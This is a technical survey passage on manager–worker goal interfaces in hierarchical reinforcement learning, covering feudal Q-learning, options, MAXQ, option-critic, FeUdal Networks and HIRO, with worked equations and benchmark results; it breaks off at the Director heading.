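# Manager–worker goal interfaces in feudal and hierarchical reinforcement learning

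## Background: reinforcement learning with managers and workers

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system splits its decisions between levels. With two levels, a higher-level policy (the manager) picks a subgoal every so often, and a lower-level policy (the worker) takes actions meant to reach it. The manager normally learns from the task reward, which the environment gives for performing the system's overall task. The worker learns from a subgoal reward, which it receives for meeting the manager's subgoal. The goal interface is everything that passes between the two, including the form of the subgoals and the information available to each. The workplace terms are a metaphor for learned functions inside one program. The metaphor dates from 1992, when Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* modelled a learning system on a fiefdom.

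### Learning from reward

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run. In their 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe this as the main difference from supervised learning.

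For example, an agent might start in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid and be able to move north, south, east or west. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the top-right corner and 0 for every other move. The state is the square the agent is on. The shortest route to the reward takes four moves.

To prefer short routes over long ones, the agent needs a measure that gives later rewards less weight, such as the discounted return r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the four-move route has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and a six-move route has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, a square next to the goal has a value of 1, a square two moves away has a value of 0.9, and the starting corner has a value of about 0.73.

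Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates such values from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and after every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the move led to, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which combines the reward just received with the highest entry at the next square. Suppose all entries in the small grid start at zero and α = 1. The agent wanders until it enters the goal. The entry for that last move becomes 1, and no other entry changes. On the next run along the same route, the entry for the move before it becomes 0.9. The first move out of the starting corner gets an entry above zero only on the fourth run.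 If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges to the correct values, although Kaelbling and colleagues warn that this may take a long time.

### Why long tasks are hard

How long an agent takes to find a reward by chance depends heavily on how far away the reward is. A simple example is the "combination lock", a toy problem from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025). The states form a row, and each has two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs about 2,000 steps on average to make ten correct choices in a row, and about two million to make twenty. If the only reward is at the far end, the agent has nothing to learn from until it gets there.

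After the agent finds the reward, information about it still has to travel back square by square. Kaelbling and colleagues report that Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge in a maze of 3,277 squares, even with the best learning rate and a rule that treated every unvisited square as a possible goal.

When rewards are rare and the agent discounts them, the difference in value between a good action and a bad one also shrinks exponentially with distance from the reward, as *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) points out. In a large open grid with γ = 0.9, a step away from the goal instead of towards it adds two moves to the route. Four moves from the goal, that mistake lowers the value by about 0.14; fifty moves away, it lowers it by about 0.001. Most current systems estimate values with a neural network instead of a table, and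 the network's errors can easily be larger than that. The errors also accumulate, because the network learns the estimate for each state from the estimate for the next. Park and colleagues trained networks on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. With one-step updates, the errors grew with distance from the end, and neither larger networks nor lower learning rates helped much. Updates that spanned 64 steps kept the errors far smaller.

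Deciding at a coarser time scale helps with all of these problems. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if a manager chooses once every K steps, a task of T steps becomes a task of roughly T/K decisions. With K = 10, for example, a 300-step task needs 30 decisions. The worker gets a short task whose reward comes soon. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, expect hierarchy to improve exploration, because the agent commits to a course for a while, and to make it easier to trace a result back to the decisions behind it. They also expect skills to carry over from one task to another. However, they warn that a badly chosen hierarchy can rule out the best behaviour, which a policy made of single actions can always represent. Finding a good hierarchy can also take more work than solving the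 task with a flat agent, one that has a single policy and no manager.

Recent evidence is also mixed. Park and colleagues tested standard flat methods on four simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion recorded steps. On the hardest task, which involves stacking and moving many cubes, success stayed at zero until they split the policy into two levels. On several other tasks, a flat agent improved a great deal from multi-step updates alone. No method solved all four tasks. Even when a manager chooses perfect subgoals, the worker may fail to reach them. When Zhou and colleagues had an ideal planner supply nearby subgoals, policies trained by imitation reached them much less often if their training had included distant goals. Policies trained by reinforcement learning were less affected.

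### Dayan and Hinton's feudal system

Dayan and Hinton's agent had to find an unknown goal square in a maze. Dayan and Hinton divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into four smaller regions, and so on down to single squares, and assigned a manager to each region. A 32-by-32 maze, the size they tested, gives 4 quarters, then 16, 64 and 256 smaller regions, and finally 1,024 single squares. Every level between the top and the bottom acts as worker to the level above and manager to the level below.

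A manager can give five orders. N, S, E and W mean that the agent should move to the neighbouring region on that side. The fifth, which the paper writes as an asterisk, means that the agent should search for the goal inside its current region. The top level covers the whole maze, so it always works under the search order. The bottom level has only the four moves, since the agent cannot search inside a single square.

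Suppose the agent is in the north-west quarter and the order from the top is East. The manager of that quarter finds which of its four smaller squares the agent occupies and looks up the Q-values for that square and the order "East". South might have the highest value, perhaps because a wall blocks the direct way. The manager passes that order to the level below, which chooses its own order in the same way at a finer scale, and so on until the lowest level takes one actual step. Because the order counts as part of the state, the best move from the same square can differ between orders. The lower levels learn what "East" means from the rewards that follow, so its meaning doesn't have to be built in.

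Two principles determine how rewards are assigned and what each level can see. Under the first, reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for obeying, "whether or not this satisfies the commands of the super-managers". Suppose the manager orders a move east when the goal is to the south. The lower level is rewarded if the agent goes east and earns nothing if it goes south, even if it enters the region the manager needed to reach. This lets the lower levels become good at moving around before the agent has ever found the goal, and it keeps a manager's mistakes from spoiling their training. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a modern overview, defines reward hiding by its consequence, that only the top manager sees the reward from the environment. Later neural systems, such as the one in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017), relaxed the principle, and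 researchers still disagree about it.

Under information hiding, each manager observes the state only in as much detail as its own orders require. A worker has no access to the order its manager received from above, and a higher manager has no access to how the manager below divided up the order it was given. A manager still needs the criterion for fulfilling each order it gives and the cost of fulfilling it.

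After a move, the system updates the Q-values at every level where the agent has changed region, but only if all the lower levels had been ordered to make that change. Without this rule, a manager that ordered East while an untrained worker went south would record the results of going south under "East". Early in training the workers seldom obey, so the upper levels have almost nothing to learn from and the lower levels learn first. The top levels then learn quickly, because a manager has only four regions to consider, while a flat agent has 1,024 squares.

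### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal system with flat one-step Q-learning in the 32-by-32 maze with a barrier. They measured how many steps the agent needed to reach the goal, averaged over all possible test locations. The feudal system did worse at first. It wasted many moves that did not carry out any higher-level order, and it had to learn not to attempt impossible orders or search in the wrong places. Later it learned much faster than the flat agent, because it could choose a distant part of the maze and go straight there. The same pattern returned when Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. The feudal system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently with movement skills it already had. Tests on other mazes suggested that the feudal system overtakes the flat one sooner as the task gets more complex.

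Dayan and Hinton also say that they made little effort to tune the learning parameters and that readers should interpret the curves with care. The comparison with one-step Q-learning also calls for some care, because that method is slow and can be sped up without a manager. In the 3,277-square maze that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, a flat agent that learned a model of the maze and concentrated its computation where estimates had just changed converged in 28,000 steps, compared with 531,000 for Q-learning. The 1992 result shows that a hierarchy can beat plain Q-learning in a maze that divides neatly into squares, but it doesn't show whether the hierarchy would have beaten a better flat learner.

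The learned policy also contained mistakes caused by how the squares divided the maze. In a smaller example, on an eight-by-eight grid, the agent went north from one square near the barrier although going south was better. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, written at the end of the 1990s, identifies a weakness that would produce such errors. Each feudal level chooses from its own table, without estimating how many steps the levels below will need to carry out its order. A route that crosses few regions can therefore look short even if it takes many steps. Dietterich's method includes the lower levels' steps in its estimates, and it performed better on the same task.

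### Reservations and later proofs

Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that their system needs a sensible division of the state space, which they supplied by hand. They also acknowledged that it can be very inefficient, because each worker has to learn every subtask its manager might set, useful or not. In the maze, the agent learned to travel east between two quarters even though no route to the current goal went that way. That learning is useful only if the goal later moves, so they recommended the design for environments where tasks change.

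Hiding information also has drawbacks. A worker that knew the order its manager had been given could sometimes do better by bypassing the manager. But if workers at every level knew this, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem, and the hierarchy would have no purpose. Dayan and Hinton worried more that coarse states can make a task insoluble. Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose, however, that a wall through the middle of a quarter lets the agent leave eastwards from the upper half but not from the lower. A manager whose state is only "north-west quarter" cannot tell the two cases apart, so no entry in its table is right for both.

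The manager also has difficulty learning because the same order has different effects as the worker improves, a problem known as non-stationarity. Dietterich objected that feudal Q-learning "does not converge to any well-defined optimal policy". Diogo Carvalho and two colleagues answered part of this objection in 2023 by proving that Q-learning can converge at both levels of a two-level hierarchy. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) summarises the proof. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) proves convergence for a version in which each level's learning affects the other's. Its main condition is that the manager's learning steps become vanishingly small relative to the worker's, so that the worker has in effect finished adapting before the manager's next change.

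Manenti and Iannelli also repeated the test with a moved goal in a small grid of rooms. A system that had already learned one goal took about 6,816 episodes to learn a second, about a fifth fewer than the 8,620 needed by the same kind of system trained from scratch. This supports the 1992 claim that a worker's skills remain useful after the goal changes. However, the proof does not settle Dayan and Hinton's more serious worry, because its manager sees the full state and not just a coarse region.

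## Delegating by options and predefined subtasks

Dayan and Hinton's managers could give five fixed orders, all about where to go on a map. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, described a more general arrangement in which the manager chooses from a set of options. An option consists of a start set (the states in which the manager may choose it), a policy that picks the actions while the option runs, and a stopping rule β(s), the probability that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s. For example, an option for opening a door can start only where there is a door. Its policy picks the actions for reaching and turning the knob, and the option stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always stops after one step.

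The manager passes down only the name of an option and chooses again when that option stops. In the simplest case a programmer has written the options' policies in advance, so the workers have nothing to learn and need no subgoal reward.

### Learning to choose among options

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, and every action takes one step. In a semi-Markov decision process, actions can take different numbers of steps. Sutton and colleagues showed that a manager choosing among a fixed set of options faces a semi-Markov decision process. Where an option ends, how long it takes and how much reward it collects depend only on the option and the state in which it started, so the manager can treat it as one long action. This result requires each option to stay fixed, so if the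 workers are still learning, the manager's problem becomes non-stationary.

Q-learning needs only a small change. When an option o that started in state s stops after k steps in state s′, the manager updates one entry:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here r is the discounted sum of the rewards collected while the option runs, and the maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. In the three-by-three grid described earlier, a flat agent needed four runs before its first move had an entry above zero. Suppose an option covers the first three moves. On the first run, the entry for the last move becomes 1. On the second, the entry for the option becomes 0.9³ × 1, or about 0.73, which is the correct value of the starting corner.

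Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They supplied eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. When the goal was in a hallway, an agent using the options reached it much sooner than one using single actions, even in the first episode. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone did worse than the alternatives in the long run, because the agent could reach the goal only by chance while walking between hallways. Adding single actions fixed this but reduced the options' advantage. Klissarov and colleagues describe the same limitation in a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves a lot of learning until the robot meets a stuck door that it has to push and jiggle.

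### MAXQ and its tree of subtasks

Writing a complete policy for every option can be hard. In Dietterich's MAXQ method, the programmer defines the subtasks and the workers learn how to perform them. Each subtask has a rule for when it ends, a list of the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each state in which it can end. The pseudo-reward is a subgoal reward based on how good each ending is. The worker learns from it, but it doesn't count towards the task reward.

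Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to fetch a passenger from one of four places and deliver the passenger to another. Each action gives a reward of −1, and a delivery gives a reward of 20. The top-level task uses two subtasks, Get and Put, which both use a third, Navigate, to drive to a given place. Navigate doesn't need information about whether the passenger is on board, and Get doesn't need the destination. Much of MAXQ's speed depends on this form of information hiding, and with it MAXQ learned much faster than flat Q-learning.

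To compare its choices, a manager adds two estimates:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward expected while subtask a runs, and C(i, s, a) is the reward expected from then until the manager's own task i is complete. Suppose the taxi is one square from the passenger. Get takes two actions, a move and a pickup, each with a reward of −1, so V is −2. Delivery then takes eight more actions and earns 20, so C is 20 − 8 = 12 and the total is 10. The feudal managers had no equivalent of V(a, s).

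### When the best exit is on the wrong side

Dietterich distinguishes two standards for a learned hierarchy. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns as much task reward as any policy the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is optimal for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can earn much less task reward than a hierarchically optimal one.

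Dietterich illustrates the difference with a room that has two doors. In this version, which uses invented numbers, an agent has to leave the room and then walk to a goal, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step. The manager has a single subtask for the first part, "leave the room", which ends at either door. The near door is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the goal, while the far door is 4 steps from the agent and 5 from the goal.

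| Door | Steps to door | Steps afterwards | Whole path | Worker's score, no pseudo-reward | Worker's score, pseudo-reward of 5 at far door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | 13 | −3 | −3 |
| Far | 4 | 5 | 9 | −4 | +1 |

Without a pseudo-reward, the worker takes the near door, and the whole path is 13 steps long. That policy is recursively optimal, since no policy could leave the room or get from the near door to the goal in fewer steps. The hierarchically optimal path is 9 steps long. The worker didn't exploit anything, since it left the room as the subtask required, but the subtask didn't specify that the choice of door matters.

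A pseudo-reward of 5 for ending at the far door fixes this. Any bonus above 1 would work from the agent's current square, but the subtask has to work from every square in the room. From a square one step from the near door and four from the far one, the far door is still better overall, at 9 steps against 11, but with a bonus of 2 the worker would choose the near door. A bonus of 20 is too large. A worker one step from the near door and eight from the far one would walk to the far door and take 13 steps instead of 11. The safe choice is 5, the difference between the steps remaining after each door. The designer therefore had to know how many steps remained after each door, which is part of what the system was meant to learn. The right bonus also changes if the goal moves.

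Dietterich points out that this problem does not arise when a subtask can end in only one state. If each door had its own subtask, the manager could learn from the task reward to choose the far one. This gives the manager a longer list of choices, and the designer still has to realise that the doors need separating. Dietterich also describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin, which starts with guesses for the pseudo-rewards and revises them using the values it computes. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole problem repeatedly and is not always faster than a flat method.

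Dietterich gave good endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and bad ones a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well in his experiments, but he found it easy to define endings wrongly. For example, if the subtask for the second room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success, the nearest success from most squares is a door back into the first room. The agent then walks back and forth between the rooms forever, even though each worker completes its subtask every time.

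Dietterich accepted these risks because recursive optimality makes subtasks reusable. A worker that ignores what comes next can learn its subtask once and reuse it wherever a manager needs it, as Navigate does for both Get and Put, but ignoring later steps also causes the mistake at the doors.

### Option-critic: no subtasks and no subgoal reward

In *The Option-Critic Architecture*, Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) replaced the designer's guesses with learning. The programmer chooses only the number of options, and the system learns the manager, the options' policies and their stopping rules together from the task reward. Unlike with reward hiding, a worker's updates depend on the return for the whole path, so a worker leaving the two-door room could learn to prefer the far door.

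The system learns estimates of how much return each option will bring from each state. An option's policy shifts towards actions with higher estimated return. The update to its stopping rule depends on the option's advantage in the state s′ where the agent has just arrived:

A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with option o, and V(s′) is the value of letting the manager choose again. Training raises the probability of stopping in s′ when the advantage, Q(s′, o) − V(s′), is negative and lowers it when the advantage is positive.

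Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic in a version of the four-room grid, moving the goal after 1,000 episodes. Averaged over 350 runs, option-critic recovered faster than two flat agents. With four or eight options, the options tended to stop near doorways without being programmed to treat doorways as useful. Option-critic also scored higher than DQN, a flat method, on three of four Atari games.

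### Why the options collapse

Option-critic can fail in two ways that effectively eliminate its hierarchy, both described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025). In one, options shrink until each lasts a single action, so the manager in effect controls every step. In the other, one option never stops and performs the whole task, so the manager makes only one choice. The paper shows an example from its navigation task in which the same option is active in every state along the path.

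The task reward allows both outcomes because it depends only on the actions taken in the environment. The nine-step path through the far door gives the same return whether one option takes all nine steps, three options take three each, or the manager chooses again at every step. A flat policy can achieve the best possible return, so training on return alone gives no reason to divide the work usefully, or at all.

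The stopping rule is also biased towards switching. If V(s′) is the value of the best available option, that option has an advantage of zero and every other option has a negative one, so the updates can raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. Liu and Jing (2026) conclude in *When Do Options Help?* that the drift towards constant switching follows from the objective itself and isn't an accident of training. If V(s′) is instead an average over the options the manager might pick, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes it, the best option has a positive advantage and can persist. That advantage is small, however, when the manager nearly always picks the best option.

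### Charging for each switch

Bacon and colleagues had noticed that options became shorter over time on the Atari games. They added 0.01 to every advantage so that an option only slightly worse than the best would still continue. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) gave a rationale for this correction. They argued that choosing an option takes computation, while following one takes little, so the agent should receive a penalty η, called the deliberation cost, each time an option stops. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its discounted length is 1/(1 − γκ) and the penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, that is about 0.11η, compared with η for an option that stops after every action.

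In the update for the stopping rule, A(s′, o) becomes A(s′, o) + η, so an option grows more likely to stop only where it is worse than the alternative by more than η. This changes which policy is best, because a policy with slightly lower task reward but fewer switches can now score higher. The penalty discourages options from stopping too often, but it doesn't prevent the other failure, in which one option runs for the whole task. An option that never stops is never penalized, so a high enough η makes this failure more likely.

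Harb and colleagues tested the cost on four Atari games. Without it, the probability of an option stopping rose quickly to 100%. With it, options in the maze-like game Amidar lasted for long stretches and stopped mainly at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction. The effect on scores was much less regular. In Asterix, the agent scored 1,950 without the cost, 8,700 with η = 0.025 and 2,450 with η = 0.03. In Hero, it scored 2,625 without the cost and 0 with η = 0.005, although larger values raised the score above 13,000. In all of these runs, the agent also took the cost of future switches into account. Choosing η is difficult partly because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, which differs from game to game. Option-critic therefore spares the designer from guessing pseudo-rewards but still requires tuning η.

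### Longer options are not always better

*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) compared several switching costs in the four-room grid, using four options and ten training runs for each method. Without a switching cost, an option lasted 1.46 steps on average and the agent needed about 27 steps to reach the goal. The paper also tested a cost proposed in 2025, which falls as an option lasts longer. With this cost, options lasted about 27 steps and the agent changed option roughly once per episode, but the path to the goal grew to about 69 steps. The cost prevented constant switching but led to nearly the opposite problem, with options lasting too long.

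Ammoura and colleagues proposed a penalty for stopping an option, equal to the gap between its estimated value and that of the best alternative, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. Training the penalty to maximise return would drive it to zero, because it can only reduce the return, so they train a separate estimate to match the gap. With this penalty, the agent reached the goal in about 19 steps, the shortest average path of any method they tried, using options that lasted only 3 steps.

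They also tested how the methods cope with change in Pinball, a game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. In the first ten episodes after the goal moved, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with the value-based cost, compared with 18% with a fixed cost and 15% with the duration-based one. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points. Still, the direction of the result makes sense, because when the goal moves, the current option loses value and the cost of abandoning it falls without anyone retuning it.

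### Whether the stopping rule matters at all

Liu and Jing asked why option-critic improves as the number of options grows, which people had often taken as evidence that longer-lasting behaviours help. They trained the usual system in the four-room grid alongside a version that they forced to stop after every step, so that no option could last. They then froze the policies and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, with a cap of 1,000. These are their results when every step costs 1:

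| Number of options | Learned stopping | Forced to stop every step | Forced to stop every step, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

The first two columns of results are almost the same, so the gain from extra options in this test did not depend on how long they lasted. In the original setting, with a reward only at the goal, learned stopping shortened paths by 12 to 24% with two options but lengthened them by 11 to 37% with eight. Liu and Jing's explanation is that the stopping rule can interfere with exploration. If the current option looks better on the existing estimates, the rule keeps it running, and the manager never tries a less-explored option. They prove that in the worst case the resulting loss grows in proportion to the length of training, though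 in other cases the interference helps.

Extra options helped because they compensated for a fault in the workers. Option-critic's standard settings in this grid multiply each update to an option's policy by 250. A small early advantage can therefore make one action almost certain, after which the worker hardly ever tries the others and stops learning in that state. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. In one version of the grid, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options there were. But the chance that every option was stuck on a wrong action in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

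The last column gives results for workers that took a random action 10% of the time during training. One option was then enough, and adding more made the results worse. Exploration also helped with a single option in neural-network versions of the task, but the effect of learned stopping varied too much there to draw a conclusion.

This is strong evidence against one popular reading of option-critic's results. But the exact calculations come from a 104-square grid with a fixed goal, so they don't explain why option-critic recovered faster when Bacon and colleagues moved the goal. The proofs cover stopping rules that learn from return alone, and Liu and Jing leave open whether a deliberation cost can do better. Ammoura and colleagues don't settle that question either, because they compared versions of option-critic only with each other, and not with a single-option agent or one forced to stop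 at every step. They also multiplied policy updates by 25 in the four-room grid, so some of their workers may have had the same fault.

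## Delegating by learned goals: FeUdal Networks, HIRO and Director

A manager can send the worker a vector (a list of numbers) describing a desired result, such as a place or a direction of travel, instead of naming an option. Because the worker receives this vector along with the state, one worker can serve every subgoal the manager can express, and designers don't have to fix the number of subtasks in advance.

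Dayan and Hinton's managers also gave orders of this kind, but a person divided up the maze and chose the five possible orders in advance. FeUdal Networks (2017), HIRO (2018) and Director (2022) use neural networks instead of tables, and their managers learn to choose goals from a very large range.

### FeUdal Networks: a goal is a direction

Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind presented their system, FuN for short, in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It learns to play video games from the screen image. At each step t, information flows through it as follows:

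1. A shared network turns the image into a vector, which goes to both the manager and the worker.
2. The manager converts that vector into its own description of the situation, the state vector s_t. A network with memory then outputs a goal g_t, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters.
3. The system adds up the goals from the last c = 10 steps, and a matrix φ reduces the sum to a vector w_t of 16 numbers.
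4. The worker, which has a memory of its own, outputs a matrix U_t with one row of 16 numbers for each available action. Multiplying U_t by w_t gives every action a score, and a standard function (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose w_t had two numbers instead of 16, and the rows of U_t were (2, 0) for "left" and (0, 2) for "right". If w_t is (1, 0), the scores are 2 and 0, and the worker goes left with probability 0.88. If w_t is (0, 1), the worker goes right with the same probability.

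FuN's manager sets a goal at every step, not once every ten steps. Adding up recent goals makes the instructions to the worker change gradually, and the parameter c determines how far ahead each goal is aimed.

By design, the matrix φ has no bias, the learned constant that neural network layers usually add to their output. With a bias, training could shrink φ to zero and leave w_t equal to the bias, and the worker would then act the same way whatever the goal. Without one, shrinking φ to zero makes every score zero and every action equally likely, so the worker can't ignore the goals and still play well. It could still respond to them in ways unrelated to their direction, which the subgoal reward is meant to prevent.

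**Training the manager.** The usual way to train such a network would be as a single unit, with the worker's errors also adjusting the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this because the goals would become internal numbers with no particular meaning. In FuN, no training signal passes from the worker to the manager, which learns only from the task reward:

∇g_t = A_t ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)

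The advantage A_t is the return the agent received minus the manager's estimate of that return. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The symbol ∇ marks a gradient, the direction of change to the manager's network that increases a quantity fastest.

Suppose the goal was (0.6, 0.8) and the state moved by (1, 0) over the next ten steps, which gives a similarity of 0.6. The update turns the goal towards (1, 0), the direction the agent took, if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. The manager can therefore learn from a movement it didn't set as a goal, whereas Dayan and Hinton's system ignored moves that no manager had commanded.

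The update is an exact policy gradient, the direction that increases expected return fastest, only if the probability of each worker movement is proportional to e raised to the movement's cosine similarity with the goal. Training the worker to follow goals should make this roughly true over time, but it may not be true at the start. The update also treats the state vectors as fixed. Otherwise, the manager could improve the match between movements and goals by changing how it describes states instead of choosing better goals.

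**Training the worker.** The worker's subgoal reward looks back over the last c goals and averages how well the movement since each one matches it:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i}), for i = 1 to c

With c = 2, suppose the last two goals were both (1, 0) and the state moved from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The last step was at right angles to its goal, so their similarity is 0. The movement over both steps, (1, 1), has a similarity of 0.71 with the earlier goal. The reward is the average of the two similarities, about 0.35.

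The worker maximises the task return plus α times the subgoal return, where α is between 0 and 1. The manager can also give more weight to distant rewards than the worker does. In Montezuma's Revenge, its discount factor was 0.999, compared with 0.99 for the worker. The manager's memory consists of ten groups of cells that take turns updating, so each group keeps information for longer.

Vezhnevets and colleagues tested FuN on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many lethal traps and few rewards. In the first room, the player earns 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door (*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A flat agent with memory and about as many parameters as FuN needed more than 300 million observations to reach 400 points, and stayed there until about 900 million. FuN solved the first room in under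 200 million, explored several others and scored up to 2,600 points. The researchers also checked which later frames best matched each goal in the first room. Two of the most common matches corresponded roughly to the ladder and the key, which had been hand-picked as subgoals for an earlier system.

A score of 2,600 is far from completing the game. An agent must visit at least 15 of the first level's 24 rooms to pass it, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). *TopoExplore* (2026) notes that Go-Explore, a later method that stores promising situations and explores onward from them, completed the level in 57.6 million frames using built-in knowledge of the game. FuN's learning curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they show its performance after a thorough search for good settings.

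On other Atari games, the results were mixed. FuN scored about seven times as much as the best flat agent on Frostbite, which requires planning and exploration, but the flat agent did better on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. On Asterix, FuN scored more than 20 times as much as option-critic, but it used a stronger underlying learning algorithm, so the difference can't all be attributed to the goal interface.

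A transfer test gives more direct evidence that the manager learned something separate from individual actions. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained FuN with each action repeated four times, then moved it to an agent without action repeats and made the manager's time scale four times longer. In every game they tried, the transferred system learned better than one trained from scratch. A flat agent benefited from the same kind of transfer in only one game.

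### HIRO: a goal is a change in the raw state

FuN learns on-policy, updating from its current behaviour and then discarding the experience, which is wasteful if the experience comes from a robot. Its learned goal space also slows learning, because directions in it mean little until the network has learned a useful description of states. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) addressed both problems in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* with HIRO ("hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction"), which stores experience and reuses it many times.

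HIRO's experiments use a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The simulator reports the ant's position, orientation and joint angles, and the manager expresses goals in those quantities. Every c steps, the manager chooses a vector g that specifies the desired change. The goal can be a change of up to 10 units in each horizontal coordinate and half a unit in height, along with changes in the orientation of the torso and the angles of the limbs. The worker observes the state and the goal, and sets the forces on the joints.

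Since a goal is a change relative to the current state, the system has to adjust it as the ant moves. After each step, a fixed rule subtracts the movement already made:

g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}

The worker's reward is the negative distance between the state it reached and the state the manager asked for:

r_t = −‖s_t + g_t − s_{t+1}‖

In an example that uses only the two horizontal coordinates, the ant starts at (0, 0) and the manager's goal is a change of (4, 3).

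| Step | Position before | Goal before | Position after | Worker's reward | Next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | −3.61 | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (3, 1) | −2.24 | (1, 2) |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | −1.00 | (0, 1) |

The ant's position before each step plus the goal always equals (4, 3), so the target stays in place while the goal shrinks. If c were 3, the manager would now choose a new goal even though the ant is still one unit short. These rewards let the worker learn from the first step, even if it never reaches a target and the manager still chooses goals poorly.

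Only the manager receives the task reward. For each period of c steps, HIRO stores the starting state, the goal, the total task reward and the final state. The manager learns from these records much as an agent choosing among options would. Both levels use the same off-policy algorithm, in which one network estimates the value of each choice and another learns to make the choice with the highest estimate. The worker trains at every step and the manager every ten steps. To correct for non-stationarity, HIRO replaces the goal in an old record with one that would lead the current worker to act roughly as the earlier worker did.

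Nachum and colleagues designed three navigation tasks where the task reward is the negative distance to the target. In Ant Maze, the ant walks around a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. If the ant walks straight ahead, it pushes the block into the only way through. It has to go left first, away from the target, which temporarily lowers its reward, and then push the block aside. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and walk across it.

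After up to 10 million steps of training, HIRO's best policies succeeded 99% of the time in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall, averaged over ten runs. A flat agent made almost no progress. FuN's code was not public, so Nachum and colleagues tested an imitation by building three of FuN's main components into their own system, without its special memory. The imitation scored zero on all three tasks, which is evidence against using those components for this robot but doesn't show how the original FuN would have performed.

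Later researchers have had trouble matching HIRO's original figures. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, ran their own version of HIRO for 10 million steps and got 9.6% on Ant Fall and 0% on Ant Push. The original figures count the best policy found during training, which raises them somewhat but is unlikely to explain a gap this large. HIRO's success seems to depend heavily on implementation details.

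### Director: a goal is an imagined state

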